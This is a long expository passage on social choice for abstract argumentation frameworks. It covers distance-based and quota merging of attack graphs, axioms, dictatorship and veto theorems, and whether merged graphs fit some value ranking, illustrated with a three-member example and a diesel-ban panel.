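In the three-member example, each attack has exactly one supporter. The nomination rule keeps all three attacks, which restores the original cycle and leaves every argument undecided. Any higher quota deletes all three, and in a graph without attacks a, b and c are all labelled in. No member reached either outcome, and no strict ranking of the values produces either merged graph.

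Majority merging works better for the diesel panel. Experts 1 and 3 accept the attack of B (artisans cannot afford new cars) on A (the ban), while only Expert 1 accepts the attack of D on A. Experts 1 and 2 accept the attacks of F on C and G, and only Expert 3 accepts the attack of G on F. All three accept the other attacks. The majority graph is therefore the same as the Borda graph, and the panel again rejects the ban.

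With an odd number of members, an attack between arguments with different values has majority support exactly when most members rank the attacker's value higher. If the majorities on pairs of values form a ranking, merging the graphs by majority gives the same result as applying that ranking. Majority merging has one advantage over Borda, because a change in a member's ranking that alters no attack, such as Expert 2's swap of fairness and infrastructure, cannot change the verdict.

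### Choosing the closest graph

*On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues, 2007) was the first study of how to merge frameworks. Its method also handles members who know of different arguments, and it starts from an objection to voting on verdicts. In a simplified version of the paper's example, one person knows that a and b attack each other, and another knows that b attacks c. The second person rejects c because they know of no attack on b. The first has never heard of c. Nobody accepts c, so it could not win any vote on verdicts. But together they know that a attacks b, which defends c.

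Coste-Marquis and colleagues also reject pooling every attack that anybody mentions. If one person thinks that f attacks e, and 999 others know both arguments and see no such attack, the pooled graph still includes the attack. The same objection applies to the nomination rule, though a group may have reasons to take every attack a member raises seriously.

Their own method has three steps. The first, *expansion*, extends each member's graph to all the arguments that anyone in the group knows. In the version they study most, members trust each other where they have no view themselves. When an argument is new to a member, the member adds an attack to or from it if everyone who knows both arguments agrees that there is one. If they disagree, the member records the attack as unknown. If they agree that there is no attack, or if nobody knows both arguments, the member records no attack.

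The second step measures how far a candidate graph is from each member's expanded graph. For each ordered pair of arguments, the *edit distance* adds 0 if the two graphs agree, 1 if only one has the attack, and ½ if the member recorded the attack as unknown. When nothing is unknown, the distance is the number of additions and deletions of attacks needed to turn one graph into the other.

The third step selects the graphs with the smallest combined distance to the members' graphs. A group can combine the distances by adding them or by taking only the largest. It can also use *leximax*, which compares the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on.

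One of their examples has four people. The first knows only a and b and thinks they attack each other. The second knows b, c and d and thinks b attacks c and c attacks d. The third and fourth both know a, b and d, but the third thinks a attacks b and d, while the fourth thinks b attacks a and d. Nobody disputes that b attacks c and c attacks d, so every closest graph contains those two attacks. Adding the mutual attack between a and b gives a graph at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 2 from the four people, a total of 6.5. A second graph, in which a also attacks d, has the same total because one person accepts that attack, one rejects it and two don't know.

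Under the maximum, the first graph instead ties with one in which b attacks a, a does not attack b, and a attacks d, because both have a largest distance of 2. Leximax selects only the first graph, since its distances are 2, 2, 1.5 and 1, while the other's are 2, 2, 2 and 1.5. The choice of rule affects the verdict. Both graphs that the sum selects have two preferred labellings, one with a and c in and one with b and d in. In the extra graph that the maximum selects, b has no attacker, so the only preferred labelling has b and d in.

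When several graphs tie, the group still has to choose which arguments to accept. Coste-Marquis and colleagues let the group accept a set of arguments if it is acceptable in all the tied graphs, in at least half of them, or in at least one.

In the three-member example, everyone knows the same arguments, so expansion changes nothing. An attack that no member accepts only adds to the distances, which leaves four kinds of candidate:

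| Candidate graph | Distance to members 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacks | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only a attacks b (member 1's graph) | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| a attacks b, b attacks c | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The full cycle | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |

The sum, the maximum and leximax all select the empty graph, which differs from each member's graph by one attack. But an argument that every member rejects is accepted in the empty graph, so a small distance between graphs does not guarantee similar verdicts.

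When the members share the same arguments and distances are summed, the method is majority voting on attacks. The total distance is a sum over members and pairs of arguments, so one can minimize each pair's contribution separately. Including an attack adds one to the distance for each member who rejects it, and leaving it out adds one for each member who accepts it. The closest graphs therefore follow the majority on every pair. If the members split evenly on an attack, both choices give the same distance, and the method keeps both versions of the graph.

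Leximax does not reduce to a vote in this way. In a three-member example from Delobelle and colleagues, the sum selects a single graph at a total distance of 5. Leximax instead selects four other graphs, each at distances of 3, 2 and 1 from the members. Each of these has a total of 6 but is at most three changes from any member, whereas the graph that minimises the sum must be at least four changes from at least one member.

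Distance-based merging always keeps an attack that nobody disputes, but it can lose an argument that everybody accepts. Coste-Marquis and colleagues give an example in which two people both accept a. The first knows that b attacks a, but thinks that c attacks b. The second knows that d attacks a, but thinks that e attacks d. The first also thinks that c attacks e, but the second thinks that e attacks c instead. Merging by sum selects four graphs, which contain neither, one or both of these disputed attacks. For a to be accepted, b and d must both be rejected, so c and e must both be accepted. This happens only in the graph with neither disputed attack.

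The loss is easy to defend here because each person accepts argument *a* without knowing one of the objections to it. The same loss can happen when everyone knows everything, and then it is harder to justify.

### Axioms for merging

In 2012, Paul Dunne, Pierre Marquis and Michael Wooldridge adapted a list of axioms from social choice theory to the merging of argumentation frameworks, but they did not check which existing methods satisfied them. Delobelle and colleagues checked both those methods and some new ones against the axioms in the 2015 conference version of their paper.

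Besides anonymity, the list contains five families of axioms. *Non-triviality* requires the merged framework to have at least one non-empty extension, so that the group can accept something, and *decisiveness* requires it to have exactly one. A weak version of each applies only when every member's framework has the property. *Unanimity* and *majority* require the result to keep whatever all or most members agree on, and each has separate versions for attacks, extensions and accepted arguments. *Closure* bars the result from containing anything that no member submitted, and its strictest version requires the merged graph to be identical to one member's. Delobelle and colleagues added *identity*, which requires merging to leave a graph unchanged if all members submit it.

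They tested the edit distance with the sum and with leximax, and also *qualified voting*, a method by Fernando Tohmé, Gustavo Bodanza and Guillermo Simari. Under qualified voting, the merged graph includes an attack of p on q only if more members support it than support the reverse attack, and more than see no attack in either direction. Every member of a privileged subgroup must also support it.

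Their own methods label each attack with its number of supporters. If the group can't accept any argument in the resulting framework, these methods delete attacks with the smallest total weight that lets it accept some. In the three-member example, the version that starts from all the attacks has to delete one of three equally weak ones. The three possible deletions produce the three members' own verdicts, and the example's symmetry gives no reason to prefer one. Another version starts only from attacks that a majority supports. No attacks remain in this example, so it accepts all three arguments.

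The table shows selected results. Some axioms do not apply to the weighted method because it returns sets of arguments rather than a graph.

| Requirement | Distance, sum | Distance, leximax | Qualified voting | Weighted, majority attacks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats all members alike | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Keeps an attack that all accept | yes | yes | no | does not apply |
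| Keeps an attack that most accept | yes | no | no | does not apply |
| Adds no attack that nobody accepts | yes | yes | yes | does not apply |
| Preserves extensions if all submit the same graph | yes | yes | no | grounded only |
| Always lets the group accept something | no | no | no | yes |
| Keeps an argument that all accept | no | no | no | no |
| Keeps an extension that all share | no | no | no | no |

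Qualified voting fails some basic tests. If every member thinks that p and q attack each other, the rule deletes both attacks because neither has more supporters than the other. However, it has the weak forms of non-triviality and decisiveness for the grounded extension, which both distance methods lack.

No method in the study satisfies the last two requirements, and Delobelle and colleagues think the requirements themselves are partly at fault. They describe three members who consider five arguments, a to e. All three members think b attacks a. The first also thinks c attacks b, the second thinks d does, and the third thinks e does. Each member therefore accepts a, c, d and e and rejects b. But each attack on b has only one supporter, so a majority vote deletes all three and keeps b's attack on a. The group then accepts b and rejects a, although every member accepts a and rejects b.

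Delobelle and colleagues consider this the natural result because two of the three members reject each attack on b, so each attack may well be one member's mistake. They add that the example also works with a hundred members and a hundred different attacks on b, where 99 members reject each attack. They conclude that axioms about attacks and axioms about accepted arguments are both sensible but belong in separate lists, since a method must give priority to one or the other. They also find decisiveness too strong, because most standards of acceptability allow several extensions.

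This defence is weaker when the graphs come from value rankings. Suppose a and b promote the same value, while c, d and e each promote a different one. Each member ranks one of those three values first and the shared value of a and b second. The attack of b on a then succeeds for everyone, and each member accepts exactly one attack on b, as in the example. None of them is mistaken. They all think that something more important than b's value counts against b, and differ only about what it is. The Borda rule also overrides this shared judgment, because the value that everyone ranks second comes out on top. A group that only has to decide about a would have good reason to object.

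### Features that every member's graph has

Chen and Endriss study such losses more generally, asking when a feature shared by every member's graph carries over to the merged graph. The answer depends on the feature and on the rule. Among rules that satisfy independence, they can often identify exactly which ones preserve a given feature.

Some of the features concern sets of arguments. A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another, and *admissible* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

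| Feature that all members' graphs share | Rules that keep it | Size of the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given set is conflict-free | every grounded rule | any |
| A given set is admissible | among quota rules, only nomination | 4 or more arguments |
| A given set is a stable extension | nomination, for example | any |
| The graph has no cycles | only rules that give someone a veto | at least as many arguments as members |
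| Some argument has no attacker | only rules that give someone a veto | at least as many arguments as members |
| A given argument is acceptable | only dictatorships | 4 or more arguments |
| A given set is the grounded extension | only dictatorships | 4 or more arguments |
| A given set is a complete or preferred extension | only dictatorships | 5 or more arguments |

The rows about vetoes cover all neutral and independent rules, and those about dictatorships cover all rules that satisfy unanimity, groundedness and independence.

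The first row follows from groundedness. If the merged graph had an attack inside the set, some member would have to accept that attack, and the set would not be conflict-free for that member.

Admissibility is harder to preserve because an attack and the answers to it can have different numbers of supporters. Suppose the quota q is at least 2, and q members accept that d attacks a. All but one of these members think b answers by attacking d, and the remaining one thinks c does. The other members accept no attacks. The set of a, b and c is then admissible for every member. But the attack on a reaches the quota and neither answer does, so the set no longer defends a in the merged graph. The nomination rule avoids this by keeping every answer along with every attack.

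The result about stable extensions is useful for value-based debates because, if a member's defeat graph has no cycles, the arguments that member accepts form a stable extension. So if all members agree on every argument, the arguments they accept are also a stable extension of the graph produced by the nomination rule. That graph may have others. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d, and d attacks a, and each argument has its own value. One member ranks the values of a, b, c and d in that order, highest first, and so drops only the attack of d on a. Another ranks them in the order c, d, a, b and drops only the attack of b on c. Both accept a and c and reject b and d. The nomination rule restores all four attacks, and the merged graph has two stable extensions, one containing a and c and the other containing b and d.

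### Cycles and vetoes

A majority vote over acyclic graphs can produce a graph with a cycle. This happens with the three members of the running example if the attacks are reversed, so that b attacks a, c attacks b, and a attacks c. Each attack succeeds for two members. Member 1, for instance, ranks x > z > y and keeps only the attacks by c on b and by a on c, so a and b are in and c is out. Every member reaches a definite verdict on every argument, but the majority graph contains all three attacks and leaves every argument undecided.

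A member has a *veto* if no attack can enter the group's graph without that member's support. Chen and Endriss prove that when there are at least as many arguments as members, a neutral and independent rule keeps graphs free of cycles only if some member has a veto. Tohmé and colleagues made a similar claim in 2008 without mentioning neutrality.

In the proof, a coalition is called *winning* if the merged graph includes an attack when exactly the coalition's members support it. Under an independent rule, whether an attack is included depends only on who supports it, and neutrality makes the rule the same for every attack. Suppose there are k arguments, and k winning coalitions such that no member belongs to all of them. Let the arguments form a ring of k attacks, each supported by exactly the members of a different coalition. No member supports every attack, so no member's graph contains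 the cycle, but the merged graph does. Therefore, if a rule prevents cycles, any k winning coalitions must share a member.

If no member belonged to every winning coalition, then for each of the n members we could pick a winning coalition without that member. These coalitions, at most n of them, would have no member in common. Since k is at least n, this contradicts the previous step. So some member belongs to every winning coalition and therefore has a veto.

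A veto is also sufficient, since deleting attacks from an acyclic graph cannot create a cycle. In the reversed example, a majority rule with a veto for member 1 drops b's attack on a and leaves member 1's graph. The unanimity rule gives every member a veto, which here deletes all the attacks, so a, b and c are all in.

Without neutrality, two people considering arguments a and b could keep the attack of a on b if either accepts it, and the attack of b on a only if both do. This never creates a cycle and gives neither person a veto, but it treats the two attacks differently. A group might want this if, for example, it thinks one side should bear the burden of proof.

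If no member's graph has a cycle, a large group can also keep cycles out of the merged graph by setting a quota that gives no member a veto. Each of the n members rejects at least one attack in any cycle of k attacks. The cycle therefore gets at most n(k − 1) votes in total, so at least one of its attacks gets at most n(k − 1)/k votes. A quota above that number excludes that attack and breaks the cycle. With seven arguments, a cycle has at most seven attacks, so a group of 100 people could use a quota of 86.

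Value-based debates usually need less than this, because the merged graph can contain only attacks from the shared framework. The only cycle in the diesel debate is the mutual attack between F and G. Each member accepts only one of these two attacks, so they can't both win a strict majority, and majority voting can't produce a cycle whatever the size of the panel.

### Why keeping accepted arguments leads to a dictator

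In Chen and Endriss's most severe result, a rule for four or more arguments must be a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity, groundedness and independence, and preserves the acceptability of every argument that all the members find acceptable. This holds under the grounded, complete, preferred and stable standards and two less common ones, whether "acceptable" means belonging to some extension or to all of them.

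The proof relies on a theorem about merging graphs of any kind. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, treat arrows that may stand for attacks, preferences or influence between people. Their theorem applies to features that have two properties. In the simplified form that Chen and Endriss use, they are:

- The feature is *implicative* if, for some fixed background of attacks, one can find three more attacks such that a graph has the feature unless it contains the first two without the third.
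- The feature is *disjunctive* if, for some fixed background, one can find two more attacks such that a graph has the feature unless it contains neither.

Suppose a neutral rule satisfies the three conditions and keeps such a feature. Take two winning coalitions, L and M. Let exactly the members of L support the first of the three attacks, exactly the members of M the second, and exactly those in both coalitions the third. Anyone who supports the first two attacks then also supports the third, so every member's graph has the feature. The group's graph contains the first two attacks because L and M are winning coalitions. Since the rule keeps the feature, the group's graph must also contain the third, so the members common to L and M are also a winning coalition.

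Next, the members of any coalition can support one of the two attacks from the disjunctive pattern while everyone else supports the other. Everyone's graph then has the feature, so the group must keep at least one of these attacks. Therefore, either the coalition or the rest of the group is winning.

Repeating the first step shows that the members common to all winning coalitions themselves form a winning coalition. This coalition cannot be empty, because groundedness rules out attacks that nobody supports. Any person in it belongs to every winning coalition, so by the second step, every coalition that includes this person wins. The group's graph therefore contains an attack exactly when this person accepts it, which makes them a dictator.

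Acceptability fits both patterns, as two examples show. For the implicative pattern, let every member accept that c attacks a, and let the three further attacks be a on b, b on c, and d on a. A member who accepts the first two without the third has the familiar cycle, in which b is undecided. In the other seven cases b is in, because a does not attack it or because an unattacked argument defeats a. For the disjunctive pattern, let every member accept that c attacks d. Then d is in if a or b attacks c, and out if neither does. The five-argument example from Delobelle and colleagues works the same way, with three possible defenders instead of two.

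An earlier version, *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017), needed to assume neutrality, which the later paper derives from the other conditions. Suppose everyone accepts that b attacks c and c attacks a, and exactly the members of some coalition also accept that a attacks b and d attacks a. Argument b is then in for every member. If the coalition can get a's attack on b into the group's graph, it must also be able to get d's attack on a into it, because otherwise a, b and c would form a cycle and b would no longer be in. Since this works for any choice of arguments, the same coalitions can get any attack into the group's graph.

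Endriss and Grandi derive Arrow's theorem from their own theorem by treating a ranking as a graph whose arrows run from better to worse options. If p is above q and q is above r, then p must be above r, which is an implicative pattern. One of any two options must also be above the other, which is a disjunctive pattern.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem does not automatically apply to value-based debates. Its proof relies on a member who accepts the attacks of a on b, b on c and c on a. No strict ranking produces such a graph unless the three arguments have the same value, in which case every member must accept all three attacks. Chen and Endriss mention value-based frameworks for future work.

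Quota rules still fail in value-based debates. The example in which each member has a different reason to reject b shows this for any quota of 2 or more. It extends to larger groups by adding more arguments against b, each with its own value and a single supporter.

The nomination rule fails on the two-member diesel panel from the previous section, whose members accept the ban for incompatible reasons. Expert 2's colleague accepts B's attack on A, and Expert 2 accepts F's attack on C, the subsidies. Nomination keeps both attacks, so there is no money for the subsidies, the artisans' complaint stands, and the panel rejects a ban that both members support. The unanimity rule drops both attacks and accepts the ban, but it fails in the other example.

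Chen and Endriss note that distance-based rules, which give up independence, can guarantee that the merged graph has a given feature by considering only graphs that have it, though the closest such graph may be very hard to compute. Coste-Marquis and colleagues had suggested constraints like this, such as allowing only graphs without cycles.

A group that wants to keep its unanimous verdicts could choose the closest graph among those in which every argument accepted by all members is accepted. At least one such graph always exists, because each member's own graph qualifies. In the five-argument example, this rule excludes the majority graph, whose total distance is 3. The closest remaining graphs are the three members' own, each at a total distance of 4. The group then accepts a and rejects b, as all its members do, but it must still choose among three graphs that each give a different reason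 for rejecting b.

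## Whether a merged graph still fits some value ranking

If a group publishes its merged graph as the reason for a verdict, someone is likely to ask which value ranking it reflects. There may be none, because merging graphs that each follow from a value ranking can produce a graph that follows from no ranking. The members' graphs can also differ in ways that disagreement about values would not explain.

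### Could values explain the members' graphs?

Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) work out when value differences alone can account for a group's graphs in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. They call a profile of graphs *rationalisable* if there are a shared attack relation, an assignment of one value to each argument, and a preference order over the values for each member that together reproduce every graph exactly. If a member knows arguments p and q, their graph must contain the attack from p to q exactly when the shared relation contains it and the member does not rank q's value above p's. Members may know different arguments, and their orders may include ties and values they cannot compare, unlike an audience's strict ranking.

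A single graph always fits some value ranking. Its own attacks can serve as the shared attack relation, and a member who is indifferent between all the values keeps every attack.

Even two people's graphs may not fit any value rankings over a shared attack relation. Suppose one person accepts the attacks of a on b, b on c and c on a, and another accepts none of them. The shared relation must contain all three, since ranking values can't add an attack. The person who rejects them must then rank b's value above a's, c's above b's and a's above c's, which is impossible. These two people must therefore differ over something other than values, perhaps how they understand one of the arguments.

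Airiau and colleagues suggest that online debating platforms could use cases where no value rankings fit the participants' judgments. Suppose one participant thinks argument A defeats argument B, another thinks B defeats A, and a third sees no defeat either way. The third would have to rank each argument's value above the other's, which is impossible. The platform could ask that participant whether they really see no conflict.

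When the shared attack relation is known, a member's graph has an explanation exactly when it meets three conditions:

- every attack in the graph belongs to the shared relation;
- the attacks that the member drops do not form a cycle;
- the member keeps no attack that runs from the start of a chain of dropped attacks to its end.

We can assume that every argument has its own value, since extra values only add freedom. If an attack of p on q is dropped, q's value must rank above p's. A cycle of dropped attacks would therefore rank a value above itself, which is impossible. A chain of dropped attacks from p to r ranks r's value above p's, so an attack of p on r must also be dropped. If there is no such cycle and every such attack is dropped, these preferences are enough, and all the other attacks succeed.

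If the shared relation is unknown, one can use all the attacks that any member accepts. A smaller relation would omit an attack that some member accepts, and a larger one would only add attacks whose rejection has to be explained. One can then check each member separately and quickly. This is also possible if the group has already settled which argument promotes which value, though nobody may then drop an attack between arguments with the same value. Airiau and colleagues applied their test to an example by Coste-Marquis and colleagues, in which three people know different arguments, and found that two values were enough to explain it.

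An explanation that needs a new value for almost every argument is not very convincing, so one might want to limit the number of values, but this can make the problem much harder. Airiau and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-complete* when the limit is three or more values, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

The proof uses graph colouring, the problem of giving linked points different colours when only k colours are available. Each point becomes an argument, and each link becomes an attack. For every pair of arguments, the group includes a member who knows only those two and accepts no attack between them. If the two are linked, this member must rank one argument's value above the other's, so the values must differ. The group's graphs therefore have an explanation with k values exactly when k colours are enough.

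The construction depends on members who know different arguments. If everyone knows the same arguments, the test is fast again when the limit is two values, but Airiau and colleagues left open the case of three or more.

### A test for strict rankings

Audiences rank values strictly, which makes it harder to find a ranking that explains a given graph. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c and a attacks c, and someone drops only the attack of a on c, so they must rank c's value above a's. Airiau and colleagues can explain this graph by leaving b's value incomparable with the other two. A strict ranking cannot explain it, because the two remaining attacks succeed only if a's value ranks at least as high as b's and b's at least as high as c's, which would place a's value at least as high as c's.

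Work on a different problem provides a fast test for strict rankings. In *Choosing the Lens*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) introduced *context-dependent argumentation frameworks*, in which the arguments and attacks stay the same but whether an attack succeeds can depend on the context. For example, an argument about speed may defeat an argument about complexity before a performance reviewer but not before a reliability reviewer. In *From Contexts to Values*, they ask when one assignment of values to the arguments, with one strict ranking of those values per context, would produce the same successful attacks in each context. If each context stands for a group member, this tests whether values can explain the members' graphs when they share the same arguments and attacks.

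The test begins by giving every argument its own value, then repeats three steps:

1. For each member, put the attacker's value above the target's if the attack succeeds, and below it if the attack fails.
2. If one member's comparisons form a cycle, merge all the values in the cycle into one.
3. If any member drops an attack between arguments that now share a value, stop, because no explanation exists.

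If no cycles remain, each member's comparisons extend to a strict ranking, and the graphs have an explanation. The test merges values only when it has to, because a cycle of strict comparisons can disappear only if all the values in it are the same. With n arguments, m attacks and k members, the running time grows at most in proportion to n²k + nmk.

In the three-member example, each member's graph fits a value ranking before any merging. Member 1's graph, for instance, puts x above y, z above y and x above z, which gives the ranking x > z > y.

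In the worked example in *From Contexts to Values*, the two contexts have no joint explanation because of a cycle in which p attacks q, q attacks r, and r attacks p. All three attacks succeed in one context, so the three arguments must share a value. In the other context only p's attack on q fails, which cannot happen if p and q share a value. Either context could be explained alone. If ties were allowed, both could be explained together, since the three arguments could have different values that are tied in the first context.

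Sadowski and Chudziak also measured how often such an explanation exists in small frameworks. They checked every framework with three arguments and up to three contexts, and drew 200,000 random frameworks for each of the other combinations of argument and context counts.

| Arguments | 1 context | 2 contexts | 3 contexts | 4 contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 54.9% | 10.5% | 1.51% | 0.18% |
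| 4 | 20.3% | 0.52% | 0.009% | under 0.002% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.003% | under 0.002% | under 0.002% |

Real debates probably fit values much more often than this. The figures treat every pattern as equally likely, including the absence of an attack, so with two contexts, 80% of all possible attacks are present on average. The diesel debate has only 8 of a possible 42. Fewer attacks mean fewer comparisons and fewer chances of a cycle. If the attacks form no closed loop, even ignoring their direction, values can explain any combination of graphs.

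The result also depends on whether values can be assigned freely. A member of the diesel panel could keep or drop each of the eight attacks, which allows 256 graphs. With freely assigned values, 186 of them fit some strict ranking. The rest fail because they drop both attacks between F and G, as a quarter of all the graphs do, or because they treat the other six attacks in one of the 2 ways, out of 64, that put the values in a cycle. With the debate's own four values, only 18 graphs fit. If three members keep or drop attacks at random, the chance that values can explain all three graphs is about 13% with freely assigned values and about 0.03% with the four given ones. A group's graphs are therefore much better evidence that the disagreement comes from values if they fit values that were settled beforehand.

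A graph can also fail the test even when its author's position makes sense. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that an audience can rank a value last but cannot disregard it entirely, because attacks between arguments with that value still succeed. Someone who thinks cost is irrelevant to a decision might ignore every attack made by a cost argument, including attacks on other cost arguments. If all these arguments promote the same value, no ranking can block the attacks between them.

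### When the merged graph fits no ranking

A graph is *justifiable* if some strict ranking of the values produces it from the shared value-based framework. In the three-member example, every member's graph is justifiable, but the majority graph is not. It has no attacks, and no ranking makes all three attacks fail.

Lisowski uses the same triangle to show that allowing ties and incomparable values does not justify the empty graph. Allowing them would justify the full cycle that the nomination rule produces.

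Reversing failed attacks instead of deleting them does not help either. Sadowski and Chudziak use reversal in *Choosing the Lens*, and they object to deletion because it lets someone accept both an attacker and its target, as member 1 does with c and a. With reversal, each member of the example accepts only the argument for their top value. But the majority graph is then another cycle, in which b attacks a, c attacks b and a attacks c.

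Lisowski and colleagues prove that no quota rule always produces a justifiable graph from justifiable ones. Here a quota rule accepts an attack if at least ⌈qn⌉ of the group's n members support it, where q is a fraction and the brackets mean rounding up. Their written definition rounds down, but one supporter out of three would then count as a majority.

For any q above 0, a group of n members can hold justifiable graphs that merge into one that fits no value ranking, provided n is greater than 1/q. Suppose n arguments form a ring in which each attacks the next and has its own value, and each member keeps a different one of the n attacks and drops the rest. Values must rise along the chain of dropped attacks, so the argument at the end of the chain has the highest value. The member keeps that argument's attack, which succeeds, so the member's graph is justifiable. But each attack has only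 one supporter, and the quota is at least 2 because qn is greater than 1. The group therefore drops every attack, which no ranking can justify because the values would have to keep rising all the way round the ring.

The nomination rule fails on the same ring because it keeps every attack, and no strict ranking allows that.

When an odd-sized group merges its judgments by majority vote, the merged graph always fits some value ranking if the attacks do not link the values in a loop. A majority then prefers one value in each linked pair, and comparisons without a loop always extend to a ranking. This guarantee does not cover the diesel debate, because its attacks link the economy, fairness and the environment in a loop.

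A merged graph that fits no value ranking can still give a reasonable verdict. Suppose three diesel experts all rank infrastructure last. The first ranks the other values economy > fairness > environment, the second fairness > environment > economy, and the third environment > economy > fairness. The majorities form a cycle, so the majority graph fits no ranking. But nothing in that graph attacks G (health matters more than the economy), so G is in and F (there is no money) is out. The subsidies and charging stations are then in, the objections of artisans and of those worried about infrastructure are out, and the panel accepts the ban. The second expert's ranking gives the same verdict, so the panel could defend its decision with a coherent ranking, though not with one that matches all its majorities.

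The three-member group cannot do this. Its empty graph accepts a, b and c together, and no ranking does.

### An Arrow-type theorem for graphs

The problem remains without quotas if the group still decides each attack separately. Lisowski and colleagues prove that a rule must be a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity and independence and always turns justifiable graphs into a justifiable graph. They convert such a rule into one for combining rankings, then apply Arrow's theorem.

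Now suppose that the arguments a, b and c, with values x, y and z, all attack one another. A member who ranks x above y keeps a's attack on b and drops b's attack on a. Every ranking therefore leaves exactly one attack between any two arguments, and the directions of the attacks give the ranking.

If a rule F for merging graphs meets the conditions, we can use it to combine the members' rankings. We turn each ranking into its graph, apply F, and read the group's ranking off the merged graph. The last step works because the merged graph is justifiable, so it also has exactly one attack between any two arguments, and these attacks form no cycle.

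The new rule satisfies unanimity. If everyone ranks x above y, every graph contains a's attack on b, so F keeps it and the group ranks x above y. The rule also satisfies independence, because the group's order of x and y depends only on which members accept that attack, and they are the ones who rank x above y. By Arrow's theorem, the new rule is a dictatorship, so F always returns the dictator's graph.

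The merged graph must be justifiable in the same framework as the members' graphs. Without this requirement, a merging rule might return a cycle of three attacks among a, b and c. That cycle would be a legitimate defeat graph if the three arguments had the same value, but if they have different values x, y and z, the group could not derive a ranking of those values from it.

Because the attacks are mutual, a member who rejects one accepts the reverse one, so unanimity also covers rejections. In the three-member example the attacks run only one way, but the same proof works if the rule must also drop any attack that nobody accepts.

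The theorem also covers rules that set different quotas for different attacks, whereas the proof with the ring assumes the same quota for every attack. Endriss and Grandi show that a rule is anonymous, monotonic and independent exactly when it is a quota rule of this more general kind. Varying the quotas does not help if the rule keeps every attack that all the members accept. Such a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and it cannot be a dictatorship in a group of two or more because it treats members alike.

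### Choosing a graph that fits

A group can guarantee a justifiable result by adopting the graph of one of its members. Endriss and Grandi call this a *representative-voter rule*. Unlike a dictatorship, it can pick a different member for each profile. One version, which is quick to compute, picks the member whose graph is closest to the majority graph by edit distance.

The group adopts that member's whole verdict, so it never overturns anything all the members agree on. It keeps the unanimous verdict on the ban in the two-member diesel panel, where the Borda and nomination rules both fail. It also keeps argument a in the five-argument example, where each member has a different reason for rejecting argument b.

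The rule doesn't resolve the three-member example, because each member's graph is one attack away from the empty majority graph. In the original diesel panel, Experts 1 and 2 also tie. Expert 1's graph has one more attack than the majority graph, Expert 2's has one fewer, and Expert 3's differs in three places. Expert 1 rejects the ban and Expert 2 accepts it, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the ban is accepted, even though the majority graph gives a clear answer.

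Another remedy is to choose the justifiable graph with the smallest total distance to the members' graphs. Lisowski proposed minimising the average distance, which gives the same result. On the diesel panel, this rule picks the majority graph and rejects the ban. In the three-member example, the six rankings produce six candidates. Each member's graph has a total distance of 4 and the other three candidates have 5, so the members' graphs tie.

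Like the Kemeny rule, this rule adds up disagreements about pairs of values, but it weights each disagreement by the number of attacks between the two values. If the pairwise majorities form a ranking, the weights make no difference. If they form a cycle, the weights can decide which majority is overridden. Suppose the three-member debate gains another argument for x that attacks another argument for y. Member 1's graph now has a total distance of 6, while those of members 2 and 3 have 5 each, so member 1's verdict is no longer tied with theirs. The result changes even though nobody's ranking has, which gives people a reason to split one argument into several.

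The closest justifiable graph does not always preserve a unanimous verdict either. In the five-argument example, a ranking that puts the shared value of a and b first justifies the majority graph. The rule therefore selects that graph, which rejects a even though every member accepts it.

Lisowski and colleagues also warn that when a group has not agreed on the values behind the arguments, two value-based frameworks may explain the members' graphs equally well. The closest justifiable graph under one framework may then not be justifiable under the other.

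### Recovering rankings from the graphs

Lisowski and colleagues also propose a method that combines graph merging with voting on values. Members submit only their graphs, not value rankings. For each graph, the method selects a value ranking that would produce it. It then combines these rankings with a voting rule and applies the collective ranking to the shared framework, so the resulting graph is always justifiable.

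Airiau and colleagues describe a similar procedure that uses the Kemeny rule. In their example, the members' graphs fit the rankings C > A > B, B > C > A and B > A > C, where each letter stands for an argument's value. The Kemeny rule picks B > C > A, so the group adopts the second member's graph.

In the three-member example with values x, y and z, each graph fits only one ranking, so recovering the rankings produces the same tie. A group needs to choose a tie-breaking rule before it sees the graphs, because otherwise whoever breaks the tie can choose the verdict.

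The group must also decide in advance which ranking to select when a graph fits several. On the diesel panel, Expert 2's graph fits two rankings, and under the Borda rule the choice between them can decide whether the panel accepts the ban. The choice can also affect the result under the Kemeny rule. If the method places infrastructure above fairness for Expert 2 and uses the other experts' actual rankings, three collective rankings tie, and one of them would lead the panel to accept the ban.

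When a group hasn't agreed on the values behind the arguments, several value-based frameworks may fit the same graphs. Lisowski and colleagues prove that with four or more values, any unanimous voting rule other than a dictatorship violates independence, so its result can depend on which framework is used. The group therefore has to fix one framework for each profile of graphs.

Once these choices are fixed, each profile leads to exactly one merged graph, and the method inherits some properties of its voting rule. If the voting rule satisfies unanimity, the method keeps every attack that all the members accept, because either every recovered ranking puts the attacker's value above the target's or the two arguments share a value. Anonymity carries over if the method selects the same ranking for the same graph, whoever submits it. Lisowski shows that monotonicity carries over when the result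 does not depend on which rankings one recovers. Independence also carries over, but Arrow's theorem makes this of little use with three or more values.

The inherited unanimity preserves the members' agreement on attacks, but not necessarily their agreement on verdicts. With the Borda rule and the two experts' actual rankings, for example, the diesel panel still rejects the ban that both experts support.

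If values cannot explain the members' graphs, there are no rankings to recover. Airiau and colleagues advise such groups to use a different method and to look at where the explanation fails, since the members may disagree about which values the arguments promote or what the arguments mean.

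## Voting on arguments one at a time

The Borda rule and a majority vote on attacks can both reject an argument that every member accepts. A group that cares most about its members' verdicts can avoid this by voting on them directly. Each member labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided", and the group gives each argument the label that most members gave it.

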